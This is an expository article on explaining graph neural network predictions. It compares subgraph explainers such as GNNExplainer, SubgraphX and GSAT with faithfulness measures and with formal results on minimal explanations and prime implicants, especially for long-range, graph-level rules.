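# Local subgraph explanations and long-range, graph-level explanations in graph neural networks

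## What graph neural networks compute for a node and for a whole graph

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins a pair of nodes. The nodes and edges can represent the atoms and bonds in a molecule, or the users of a social platform and the contacts between them. Researchers have applied these networks to many problems, including drug discovery, recommendation, fraud detection and traffic forecasting.

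Graph neural networks, like other neural networks, output predictions without explanations, and researchers have developed many methods to explain the predictions afterwards. Most of these methods return a subgraph, a part of the input meant to account for the output. Whether a small subgraph can do that depends on how the network combined its input.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) represents a graph as $G=(V,E,X)$, where $V$ is the set of $n$ nodes, $E$ is the set of edges, and $X$ is a table with one row of numbers per node. The row $x_v$ holds the features of node $v$, such as the element and charge of an atom or the age of an account. Edges can also have features, such as the type of a bond.

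In a node-level task, the model gives an output for each node. Usually the labels of some nodes in one large graph are known, and the model predicts the rest. For example, the operators of a social network may know that certain users are spammers and want to classify every other user. In a graph-level task, the model gives one output for a whole graph. The training data are many separate graphs, such as molecules that chemists have already tested for mutagenicity (the tendency to damage DNA), and the model predicts the label of a new molecule.

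A graph neural network's prediction for a node or a whole graph must not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. Renumbering the atoms of a molecule must not change its predicted solubility, and renumbering users must reorder their predicted labels in the same way. This is why sums and averages appear at every stage described below.

### Message passing and the receptive field

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were versions of one scheme, which they named message passing. Every node holds a vector $h_v$, which starts out as the node's own features. Each layer of the network then updates all these vectors at once:

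$$m_v^{(t+1)}=\sum_{w\in N(v)} M_t\big(h_v^{(t)},h_w^{(t)},e_{vw}\big),\qquad h_v^{(t+1)}=U_t\big(h_v^{(t)},m_v^{(t+1)}\big).$$

$N(v)$ is the set of direct neighbours of $v$, and $e_{vw}$ holds the features of the edge between $v$ and $w$. The function $M_t$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U_t$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's current vector. Training fits $M_t$ and $U_t$, and the same two functions apply at every node, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a common variant, the message is the neighbour's vector scaled down according to how many neighbours each of the two nodes has.

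Nothing in the update reaches past a direct neighbour. Distance comes only from repetition, as a path of six nodes makes plain:

1 — 2 — 3 — 4 — 5 — 6

In the simplest update, each node adds its neighbours' values to its own. The last column below gives the weights of the six original values in node 1's value.

| Layers | Nodes that can affect node 1 | Nodes that can affect node 3 | Weights of inputs 1 to 6 in node 1 |
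|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 1–6 | 4, 5, 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 9, 12, 9, 4, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 1–6 | 1–6 | 21, 30, 25, 14, 5, 1 |

The nodes that can affect a given node's final vector make up its receptive field. With $L$ message-passing layers, these are the nodes within $L$ hops. The zeros in the table are therefore exact and do not depend on training. In a three-layer network, changing the features of nodes 5 and 6 cannot change node 1's vector. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) states this limit as a theorem for message-passing networks in general. This makes node-level predictions much easier to explain, because features outside the receptive field cannot be part of the reason.

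In the bottom row, five layers bring node 6 into the receptive field of node 1, but node 6 has a weight of 1 out of a total of 96. The numbers would differ in a trained model, which has its own weights, but being in the receptive field still only means that another node *can* affect node 1.

On graphs that branch, a node's receptive field can also grow exponentially with depth. If no node has more than four neighbours, a bound from Muschalik and colleagues allows at most 85 nodes within three hops. With up to a hundred neighbours each, it allows about ten thousand within two. The network has to fit the information from all these nodes into a vector of fixed length, and the resulting loss of distant information is called over-squashing. Adding layers as a remedy has drawbacks too, because the vectors of different nodes then drift towards a common value (over-smoothing) and, according to Bahi,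 accuracy tends to fall after a few layers.

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that in large real networks, even a node's two-hop neighbourhood can contain hundreds or thousands of nodes, more than a person can take in from a picture.

### From many nodes to one output

For a node-level task the model feeds the final vector $h_v^{(L)}$ of each node into a small classifier, and the work is done. A graph-level task needs one more step, the readout, which combines all the node vectors into a single output:

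$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\Psi\big(\{h_v^{(L)} : v\in V\}\big)\Big).$$

$\Psi$ pools the vectors in a way that ignores their order, and $\sigma$ turns the pooled vector into a score. The character of $\sigma$ matters a good deal for explanation. A linear readout is a sum or mean followed by a linear layer. With a sum it becomes

$$\hat y = W\sum_{v} h_v^{(L)} + b=\sum_{v} W h_v^{(L)} + b,$$

and the right-hand side shows that the score is a plain total of separate contributions, one from each node and its receptive field. A deep readout puts further nonlinear layers after the pooling, and the total no longer splits up in this way.

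In the six-node path, a network with a single message-passing layer produces final vectors that each depend on at most three consecutive nodes. With a linear readout, no term contains both node 1 and node 6, so the effect of altering node 1 does not depend on node 6. A simple nonlinear readout could square the sum of the vectors. If the vectors are treated as single numbers, the expansion of $(h_1+\dots+h_6)^2$ contains the term $2h_1h_6$. The effect of altering node 1 then depends on node 6, five hops away, although no message travels between them.

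Muschalik and colleagues proved in general that, with a linear readout, a set of nodes has no joint effect on the score unless the whole set fits inside the receptive field of a single node. Two nodes can therefore interact when they are up to $2L$ hops apart, not just $L$. In a three-layer network on the path, for example, nodes 1 and 6 can interact in the graph's score because both lie in the receptive field of node 3, even though neither appears in the other's final vector. Deep readouts have no such limit. When the same researchers trained a two-layer GCN on a mutagenicity dataset with each kind of readout, the two models performed about equally well, but only the one with the deep readout had interactions outside the receptive fields.

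(The theorem concerns the raw score. Converting scores into class probabilities is itself a nonlinear step, so a decomposition into node contributions has to stop short of it.)

Linear and deep readouts are both in ordinary use. Muschalik and colleagues describe linear readouts as the norm in benchmark evaluations, and Bahi finds that elaborate pooling seldom improves much on a sum or a mean. But the graph-level models in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) end in a multilayer perceptron, a small nonlinear network, so their readouts are deep. Anyone explaining a graph-level prediction should first find out which kind of readout the model has.

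### Global attention and virtual nodes

Two common additions let distant nodes exchange information before the readout. The first is global attention, the defining part of a graph transformer. Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Virtual Nodes*, give the layer of one widely used design, GPS, as

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)}=f\Big(h_{i,\mathrm{loc}}^{(\ell+1)}+Q^{(\ell)}\sum_{k=1}^{n}a\big(h_i^{(\ell)},h_k^{(\ell)}\big)\,h_k^{(\ell)}\Big).$$

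The term $h_{i,\mathrm{loc}}$ is the result of ordinary message passing, $Q$ is a learned matrix and $f$ is a small neural network. The sum runs over every node in the graph, and the attention weight $a$ sets how much node $k$ counts for node $i$. On the path, information from node 6 reaches node 1 in one layer, scaled by the weight the model computes for that pair. The model has to compute a weight for every pair of nodes, which means 900 weights for a molecule of 30 atoms and a trillion for a network of a million users. Attention on its own also doesn't use the edges, so designers usually add numbers describing each node's position in the graph to that node's features.

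A virtual node is a cheaper device. The designer adds one extra node, connected to all the others, and lets it take part in message passing:

$$h_{\mathrm{vn}}^{(\ell+1)}=U_{\mathrm{vn}}\Big(h_{\mathrm{vn}}^{(\ell)},\tfrac1n\sum_{j}h_j^{(\ell)}\Big),\qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)}=U\big(h_i^{(\ell)},m_i^{(\ell+1)},h_{\mathrm{vn}}^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Any two nodes are now at most two hops apart. Information from node 6 reaches the virtual node in one layer and node 1 in the next, but it arrives as part of an average. Southern and colleagues proved that with an averaging virtual node, all nodes more than two hops from node $i$ in the original graph have the same influence on it over two layers, whereas attention can give one distant node more influence than another. They also proposed a variant that relaxes this uniformity with the same order of computational complexity.

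With either addition, every node's receptive field is the whole graph after one or two layers. The exact zeros in the table disappear, and the reason for a node's label is no longer guaranteed to lie nearby.

### Two meanings of "local" and "global"

The literature on explanation uses "local" and "global" in different senses, sometimes within a page. In *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) call node-level tasks local and graph-level tasks global. They also call an explanation local if it concerns a single input and global if it concerns a dataset, and a little later they tie local explanations to the neighbourhood of the data instance. All these uses are defensible, but they do not imply that a graph-level prediction needs a "global explanation", as a reader who conflates them might conclude.

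Explanations can differ in the range of inputs they cover. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) separates instance-level explanations, which account for individual predictions, from model-level explanations, which describe what the model has learned over a whole dataset. Armgaan and colleagues call these local and global explanations. Within a single graph, explanations can also differ in whether they point to a neighbourhood or to interactions across the entire graph.

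The two senses vary independently. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) covers only model-level explanations, which are global in the first sense, but still divides them by size into local ones, such as a single NO₂ group, and global ones, which resemble a complete input graph. Size is close to reach but not the same, since a large pattern may consist of pieces that the model scores separately.

Combining scope with reach gives four kinds of explanation. The first example in the table below is based on a mutagenic molecule that Muschalik and colleagues analysed, and the fraud rule adapts an illustration from Armgaan and colleagues. The two examples on the right use the diameter of a graph, which is the greatest distance between any two nodes, measured along the shortest route.

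| | A neighbourhood | The whole graph |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction (instance-level) | "The model labels this molecule mutagenic because of this NO₂ group." | "The model gives this graph a diameter of 20 because these two nodes lie 20 hops apart and no pair lies farther apart." |
| A class (model-level) | "The model flags accounts that average under 100 dollars per transaction, make more than ten a week, and differ in frequency from most of their neighbours." | "The model labels a graph elongated whenever some pair of nodes lies more than 20 hops apart." |

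The question here concerns the upper row of the table. Subgraph explanations suit predictions in the upper left cell, but it is unclear how well they explain predictions in the upper right. Model-level explanations matter mainly as a possible way around this problem.

Recognising a motif, a small recurring pattern of nodes and edges, means establishing that nodes joined in that pattern exist. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) expresses this kind of claim in formal logic, and we can support it by pointing to the nodes. We can also point to a route of 20 hops between two nodes, but the route alone does not show that the graph contains no shortcut between them or that no other pair is farther apart.

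Whether a task is node-level or graph-level does not determine whether it is local or long-range. A molecule's mass, for example, is a graph-level quantity, but it involves no interaction between atoms because each atom adds its own mass regardless of the others. Bamberger and colleagues formally define range as the average distance between interacting nodes, weighted by the strength of the interaction. By this measure, any output that only sums a function of each node has a range of zero.

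Miglior, Tolloso and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, judge two standard graph-level benchmarks, solubility and HIV inhibition, to be predominantly short-range because they reduce to counting small substructures. Of their own five long-range tasks, two are graph-level (predicting a graph's diameter and a molecule's total energy) and three are node-level. The node-level tasks are to predict each node's distance from a marked source, each node's distance to the node farthest from it, and the electric charge on each atom, which can depend on distant parts of the molecule. The graphs in the synthetic tasks have diameters of 17 to 40 hops, so a message-passing network with three layers and no global connections cannot gather the information that many of those node labels require.

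## How subgraph explanations are found and scored

Finding a subgraph that explains a prediction is a search problem. A molecule with 30 bonds has over a billion subsets of bonds, so no method can try them all. The best-known methods that avoid this exhaustive search date from 2019 to 2022, and researchers still use them as reference points. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) counts GNNExplainer among the most popular explainers to date. It adds that most explainers account for one prediction at a time and are post-hoc, meaning that they analyse a model after it is trained. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) uses SubgraphX as its baseline. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) uses GNNExplainer and GSAT to represent two of the three main families of methods. The third family, gradient methods, scores each input by how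 strongly the output responds to changes in it and does not search for a subgraph. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares several gradient methods with GNNExplainer on node-level tasks.

### Masks over edges

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, proposed the first general method for explaining graph neural networks. For a prediction at node $v$, it looks for a subgraph $G_S$ of the receptive field, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the model's output $Y$:

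$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S),\qquad |G_S|\le K_M.$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed once the model is trained, so the method minimizes the second by looking for a small subgraph that makes the model as certain as possible when it receives nothing else. The user chooses the limit $K_M$; Ying and colleagues used 10 on their real datasets.

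Certainty alone does not tell us which class the model is certain of. When the question is why the model chose a particular class $\hat y$, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with the negative log-probability of that class. They also replace the yes-or-no choice of edges with a soft mask, which gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the messages passing along it. With the size penalty written out, the quantity to minimise is

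$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y=\hat y\mid G=A_c\odot\sigma(M),\,X=X_c\big)+\lambda\sum_{j,k}\sigma(M_{jk}).$$

$A_c$ is the table of edges in the receptive field, $X_c$ holds the features of its nodes, $M$ holds one adjustable number per edge, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts $M$ while the model $\Phi$ stays fixed. Another term pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and the method finally drops every edge with a low weight. A similar mask selects node features.

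Suppose the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.05 per edge. A three-edge subgraph on which the model gives the class a probability of 0.85 has a loss of 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.31. A twelve-edge subgraph with a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65, so the smaller one scores better.

For a node-level prediction, the mask covers only the receptive field, and an edge with no remaining route to $v$ cannot affect the output. The explanation therefore tends to be a small connected subgraph around $v$. For a graph-level prediction, the mask covers the whole graph, but the optimisation is the same. Every node can now affect the output through the readout, so the selected edges need not be connected. Ying and colleagues note this and suggest keeping only the largest connected component where the user expects a single functional group, as in chemistry. This discards any other edges the mask selected.

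GNNExplainer has to run a new optimisation for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead trained one small network, PGExplainer, to produce masks for many inputs. Its output for an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is a score $\omega_{ij}$, and a higher score makes the edge more likely to be kept:

$$\text{node: }\;\omega_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i;z_j;z_v]\big)\qquad\qquad \text{graph: }\;\omega_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i;z_j]\big).$$

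The $z$'s are the final node vectors of the model under study, and MLP is a multilayer perceptron. During training, PGExplainer draws random subgraphs according to the scores, runs the model on them, and adjusts the MLP until the predictions on the subgraphs match those on the full inputs. After training, a new explanation takes a single pass. In *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, a later and longer account of the method, Luo, Zhao and colleagues measured 11 milliseconds per explanation on one node-level task, against 651 for GNNExplainer. On a graph-level task, the times were 80 and 935 milliseconds.

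The node version includes the target node's vector $z_v$, because an edge can matter for one node's label but not another's. It covers only edges within the target's receptive field. The graph version has no target and covers every edge.

In a message-passing model without global connections, $z_i$ and $z_j$ depend only on nodes within $L$ hops, so the graph version of that formula gives an edge the same score whatever lies farther away. An NO₂ group at one end of a long molecule gets the same score whether or not there is a second group at the other end, even if a deep readout makes the first group matter only when the second is present.

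### Searching through connected pieces

A mask scores edges separately, and the edges with the highest scores may be scattered across the graph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which searches for whole subgraphs instead. It considers only connected subgraphs because, according to the paper, disconnected nodes are hard to understand. It also limits the number of nodes.

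SubgraphX explores the candidates by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used in game-playing programs. The search starts from the full graph and removes one node at a time, along with its edges. If a removal disconnects the graph, the search keeps only the largest connected piece. Once that piece is below the size cap, the search returns to the full graph and tries another sequence of removals, increasingly favouring those that led to high scores. Yuan and colleagues ran 20 of these sequences per explanation and considered at most 12 removals at each step.

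The score is an estimate of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The candidate subgraph $G_i$ counts as one player and each surrounding node as another. SubgraphX draws random sets $S_t$ of the other players and averages what the candidate adds to the model's output $f$:

$$\mathrm{Score}(G_i)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(f\big(S_t\cup\{G_i\}\big)-f(S_t)\Big),\qquad T=100.$$

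To leave a node out, the method sets its features to zero and keeps its edges. For a node-level prediction, the search starts from the target node's receptive field and never leaves that node out. For a graph-level prediction, it starts from the entire graph.

To save time, Yuan and colleagues draw the random sets only from nodes within $L$ hops of the candidate and keep all farther nodes blank. If the candidate contains the target of a node-level prediction, this excludes no nodes that affect the prediction, because they all lie within $L$ hops of the target. For a graph-level prediction, it can miss interactions, because two nodes can interact up to $2L$ hops apart with a linear readout and at any distance with a deep one.

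Yuan and colleagues compared the shortcut with sampling from all nodes on 50 molecular graphs averaging 25 nodes. Sampling from all nodes took 865 seconds per graph, compared with 78 for the shortcut. Removing the resulting explanations changed the predictions by about the same amount (0.53 for all nodes, 0.55 for the shortcut). In molecules that small, few atoms are likely to lie more than three hops from a candidate, so the result is weak evidence about larger graphs. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, judged SubgraphX unusable on large graphs because the search tree grows exponentially.

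### Building the selection into the model

All three methods take a model trained on whole graphs and run it on fragments. Miao, Liu and Li (2022) argue in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* that the model's output on a fragment may therefore misrepresent how informative the fragment is about the label. Their alternative, GSAT, is a self-explainable GNN, which learns to select a subgraph and predict the label at the same time.

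GSAT first runs a graph neural network over the whole input and computes for each edge a probability $p_{uv}$ of keeping it. It then draws a random subgraph $G_S$ with those probabilities, and the same network, with a different last layer, predicts the label $Y$ from $G_S$. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb E\big[\log P_\theta(Y\mid G_S)\big]+\beta\sum_{(u,v)\in E}D(p_{uv}),\qquad D(p)=p\ln(p/r)+(1-p)\ln\big((1-p)/(1-r)\big).$$

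The first term rewards correct predictions. The second pulls every probability towards a constant $r$, usually 0.7, which adds noise to each edge unless the prediction depends on that edge being reliable. After training, the edges with $p_{uv}$ near 1 are the explanation.

The second term is very different from a size penalty. With $r=0.7$, it is zero for an edge with probability 0.7, $0.36\beta$ for an edge that is certain to be kept, and $1.20\beta$ for one that is certain to be dropped. Nothing here pushes GSAT towards a small subgraph or requires a connected one.

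Miao and colleagues left out both restrictions on purpose, because the chemical groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbons, and a molecule can have several groups in different places. They also built a dataset in which one class of graphs contains three copies of a house-shaped motif and the other contains two. The evidence for either class is in separate pieces, and GSAT highlighted all of them. The user still has to decide how many of the top-ranked edges to include in the explanation.

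GSAT is a method for graph-level tasks. It computes each edge's probability from the vectors of its two end nodes and takes no target node as input, so each graph gets a single mask. A node-level version would need a separate mask for each target, confined to the target's receptive field. Ying and colleagues had already criticized earlier attention-based models for giving an edge the same weight for every node's prediction.

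Explanations can be unstable even when the selector and predictor are trained together. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that a self-explainable GNN often selects a different explanation when it is given its own explanation as input. On datasets where people had marked the correct edges, the changes mostly affected unimportant edges, and the important ones stayed fairly stable.

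### Three assumptions about what an explanation looks like

These methods, with the partial exception of GSAT, assume that an explanation is small, and many require it to be connected. They also treat the explanation on its own as evidence for the class. All three assumptions are reasonable when the decision depends on a motif, but doubtful when it depends on a combination of distant nodes.

The most common restriction is on size, through a cap, a penalty or both. If forty atoms each add a little to a score, a method with a cap of ten atoms has to leave out at least thirty of them. In some tasks, no small part of the graph stands out. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, trained several models that select subgraphs. On two graph-level benchmarks, one made of sentences turned into graphs, the explanations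 tended to cover the entire graph with nearly equal scores. An ordinary network with no selection step did about as well on these benchmarks, and the researchers concluded that graph neural networks may gain nothing on such data from focusing on a sparse subgraph.

Connectedness matters even more for long-range decisions. If a graph-level model's output depends on two nodes 12 hops apart, the smallest connected subgraph containing both has 13 nodes. The other 11 may be irrelevant, for example if the two nodes interact only in a deep readout. The explanation is then a 13-node chain with no indication that only the two end nodes matter.

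A connected explanation capped at ten nodes cannot contain both ends of the chain. If the chain is the only route between them, SubgraphX loses one end as soon as it removes a node in the middle, because it keeps only the largest piece.

*SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) deals with part of this problem by limiting the number of explanatory nodes rather than the size of the whole explanation. The explanation is still a connected subgraph, made up of a set $V_s$ of explanatory nodes, which includes the target, and a set $V_c$ of connectors, which lie on paths between the explanatory nodes and the target. SliceGX picks explanatory nodes that influence many others and have varied vectors, then adds the connectors. It accepts the resulting subgraph if the model gives the same label from the subgraph alone (a factual explanation) or if removing the subgraph changes the label (a counterfactual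 one).

In an example from Yu and colleagues, SliceGX first chooses nodes 1, 4 and 6 along with the target, and adds nodes 2 and 3 as connectors. This subgraph fails the check, so SliceGX swaps node 4 for node 5, which makes node 3 unnecessary. The new subgraph passes.

If two decisive nodes lie on opposite sides of a target, each six hops from it, this scheme would report three explanatory nodes and ten connectors, which is far more informative than 13 undifferentiated nodes. But a node gets the label "connector" by lying on a path, so the label does not prove that the node's own features have no effect. The definition also depends on a target node and its receptive field. Yu and colleagues make their case for node classification, and a graph-level prediction has no target node for the paths to lead to.

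SliceGX can also explain a model layer by layer, by applying the final classifier to the node vectors of an earlier layer. In one case, a model mislabelled a fraudulent review as benign. The model's prediction was correct after two layers but wrong after the third, and Yu and colleagues traced the likely cause to a benign review three hops away.

The third assumption, that the subgraph is evidence by itself, comes from the objective. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both run the model on the selected subgraph and reward a prediction that is confident or matches the one for the full graph. SubgraphX partly departs from this, since it measures what a subgraph adds when other nodes are present. The assumption holds for a model that detects an NO₂ group, because the group is present whatever surrounds it.

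It fails for the earlier example of a model that labels a graph elongated if some pair of nodes is more than 20 hops apart. A chain of 22 nodes is elongated, but a ring of 30 nodes that contains the chain is not, because the rest of the ring provides a shorter path between the chain's ends. Cutting the chain out of the ring removes that path.

### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it contains all and only what the model used. Azzolin and colleagues turn this into two measurements. Let $R$ be the explanation and $C$ the rest of the graph $G$. Sufficiency concerns what happens to the prediction when $R$ stays and $C$ changes, and necessity what happens when $C$ stays and $R$ changes:

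$$\mathrm{Suf}(R)=\mathbb E_{G'\sim p_R}\big[d(G,G')\big],\qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R)=\mathbb E_{G'\sim p_C}\big[d(G,G')\big].$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the model's predictions for the original graph and the altered one. The distribution $p_R$ covers altered graphs that keep $R$, and $p_C$ covers altered graphs that keep $C$. A good explanation has a small $\mathrm{Suf}$ and a large $\mathrm{Nec}$. Azzolin and colleagues rescale both so that higher is better, and define faithfulness as their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

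$$s=e^{-\mathrm{Suf}},\qquad n=1-e^{-\mathrm{Nec}},\qquad \mathrm{Faith}=\frac{2sn}{s+n}.$$

For example, suppose the model gives the class a probability of 0.9 when the two nodes 12 hops apart are both present and 0.1 otherwise, regardless of the other nodes. We measure sufficiency by blanking everything outside the explanation. We can measure necessity by blanking either the entire explanation or one randomly chosen node in it.

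| Explanation | $s$ | $n$, blanking all of it | Faithfulness | $n$, blanking one node | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two decisive nodes | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| The 13-node chain | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| One decisive node | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

If we blank all the nodes at once, the chain scores as well as the exact answer, because its 11 irrelevant nodes don't lower the score. If we blank one node at a time, only 2 of the 13 cases blank a decisive node, so the average change in the prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.12. The chain then scores lower than a single decisive node, even though that node alone leaves out half the reason. A method that only returns connected subgraphs cannot return the explanation in the first row.

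The common measure Fidelity+ removes the whole explanation, as in the third column. Azzolin and colleagues proved that it does not depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains, and that the same is true of a variant that deletes each edge with a fixed probability. They propose instead deleting a fixed number of edges, set in proportion to the average size of the graphs in the dataset. They tested this on GSAT explanations for a synthetic motif dataset, keeping first the top 30 per cent of edges and then the top 90 per cent. The fixed-probability variant rose only from 0.18 to 0.21, while their measure of necessity fell from 0.54 to 0.34.

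The choice of alterations can also change which model ranks highest. On the same dataset, GSAT ranked second for sufficiency when the alterations included replacing the subgraph's surroundings with those from another graph, and first when they only removed edges. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless we know how the graphs were altered.

*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* observes that researchers judge explanations on several properties but optimise them for only one. In GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, that property is close to sufficiency, and only the size penalty discourages including irrelevant parts. Necessity and sufficiency also trade off against each other as an explanation grows. Azzolin and colleagues proved that for networks expressive enough to distinguish any two different inputs, the only strictly faithful explanation is the node's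 full receptive field for a node label and the whole graph for a graph label.

Self-explainable models can also give unfaithful explanations, even though they predict from the subgraph they select. GSAT's faithfulness was only 0.35 on a synthetic dataset that it classified perfectly, and 0.27 on a set of molecules. One reason is that edges outside the explanation keep weights above zero, so they still carry information. When Azzolin and colleagues forced those weights to exactly zero, GSAT's accuracy on another synthetic dataset fell from 92 to 53 per cent. A milder change, which made the readout give more weight to nodes in the explanation, raised faithfulness on the molecules from 0.27 to 0.33 without reducing accuracy.

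## What proofs show a subgraph can and cannot say about a graph-level rule

A trained graph neural network is hard to reason about exactly, so proofs about explanations usually replace it with a classifier that follows a stated rule, such as "the graph has an edge". We then know the reason for every label and can check whether an explanation conveys it. Azzolin, Malhotra, Passerini and Teso used this approach in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* to study self-explainable GNNs on graph-level tasks.

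### Minimal explanations

A minimal explanation is the smallest subgraph that gets the same label as the whole graph. For a classifier $g$ and a graph $G$, the subgraph $R\subseteq G$ is a minimal explanation if

$$g(R)=g(G)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(R')\neq g(G)\;\text{ for every }R'\subseteq G\text{ with }|R'|<|R|.$$

The size $|R|$ can be a count of nodes, edges, features or a mixture of them. A graph can have many minimal explanations, all of the same size.

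The four researchers proved that GSAT and several related models reach their lowest possible loss exactly when they return minimal explanations. The proof assumes that the model labels every graph correctly and that its predictor would apply the true rule to any fragment as well. It also assumes a "hard" selector, which gives each edge one of only two scores. In GSAT, these are 1 for edges in the explanation and the constant $r$ for all the others. Only the edges at 1 then add to GSAT's penalty, by $\ln(1/r)$ each, so the quantity to minimise becomes

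$$\text{prediction loss}+\beta\,|R|\,\ln(1/r).$$

The prediction loss is already as low as it can be, so only the size of $R$ can still fall. If edges could take intermediate scores, GSAT's penalty would no longer simply count the edges in the explanation.

The published version of *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* limits this claim to "some popular" self-explainable GNNs. The first version, from February 2025, made the claim without that limit and called the subgraphs trivial explanations.

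### Two rules with the same minimal explanations

An explanation should tell us something about the classifier beyond the label itself. The researchers turned this into an undemanding test: if two classifiers differ, their explanations should differ on at least one graph to which both give the same label. Minimal explanations can fail it. The proof uses two rules that a graph neural network can compute:

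$$\text{"the graph has an edge": }\exists x\,\exists y\;E(x,y)\qquad\qquad\text{"every node has an edge": }\forall x\,\exists y\;E(x,y).$$

If a graph satisfies both rules, so does the subgraph formed by any one of its edges and the two nodes it joins, because that subgraph has an edge and neither node lacks one. Any smaller subgraph has no edge, so it satisfies neither rule. The minimal explanations under either rule are therefore the single edges of the graph.

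If both rules output no, the graph has no edges, and any single node is a minimal explanation under either rule. This completes the cases where the rules agree, so in those cases their minimal explanations are always the same.

Pooling explanations from many graphs, as some model-level methods do, does not help tell the two rules apart, because the pools are identical too. If we collect explanations from every graph that each rule accepts, including graphs on which the rules disagree, both collections contain only single edges. The collections from rejected graphs contain only single nodes.

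Minimal explanations can also identify the wrong part of a graph. For example, a graph with three nodes, only two of which are joined, fails the rule "every node has an edge" because of the isolated node. A user would expect the explanation to show that node. But either of the other two nodes also fails the rule when separated from its neighbour, so all three nodes are equally good minimal explanations.

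### Prime implicants

A minimal explanation only has to produce the right label when the classifier receives it alone. A prime implicant explanation has to keep the label fixed whatever else from the graph we add to it:

$$g(R')=g(G)\quad\text{for every }R'\text{ with }R\subseteq R'\subseteq G,$$

and no smaller part of $R$ may have this property. Formal work on explaining classifiers for tables and images has used prime implicants for years, and the four researchers carried the idea over to graphs.

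The table compares the two kinds of explanation on a triangle and on the graph with one isolated node.

| Graph | Rule | Label | Minimal explanations | Prime implicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | The graph has an edge | Yes | Any one edge | Any one edge |
| Triangle | Every node has an edge | Yes | Any one edge | Any two edges |
| Two joined nodes and an isolated one | The graph has an edge | Yes | The edge | The edge |
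| Two joined nodes and an isolated one | Every node has an edge | No | Any one node | The isolated node |

On the triangle, one edge is not enough to determine whether every node has an edge, because adding the third node without its edges makes the answer no. Two edges are enough because they reach all three nodes. In the last row, only the isolated node guarantees a no, since any other node's edge can be added back.

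Prime implicants are at least as informative as minimal explanations if we collect both over all graphs with a given label. A minimal explanation is itself a graph with that label, and it is its own prime implicant, because the graph contains nothing else to add and no smaller part of it gets the label. So two classifiers with the same prime implicants on all graphs also have the same minimal explanations. But two classifiers can have the same minimal explanations and different prime implicants, as the triangle example shows.

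If a rule only says that a motif is present, meaning that certain nodes exist and are joined in a certain way, every minimal explanation of a yes label is also a prime implicant. Suppose the rule is that a molecule contains an NO₂ group. The smallest subgraph labelled yes is one such group. No part of the group is enough on its own, and adding more of the molecule cannot remove the group, so the label stays yes. This supports the use of minimal explanations for motif tasks, which much research on explaining graph neural networks assumes.

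The argument works only for claims about what is present. "Some two nodes are not joined" is also an existential claim, but a larger subgraph can make it false by adding the missing edge. A larger subgraph can also make the earlier example, that two nodes are more than 20 hops apart, false by adding a shorter path.

The theorem also covers only positive labels. If a molecule has no NO₂ group, no part of it has one either. Each individual atom is then both a minimal explanation and a prime implicant of the answer "no", so a chemist learns nothing from being shown one.

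### The price of the stronger notion

A prime implicant can be large even when the rule is short. If the rule is "every node has an edge", a prime implicant for a graph that satisfies it is a minimal edge cover, which is a set of edges that touches every node and no longer does if any edge is removed. Each edge touches two nodes, so the explanation for a graph of 1,000 nodes has at least 500 edges. If the graph is a star, with one centre joined to 999 other nodes, the explanation needs all 999 edges.

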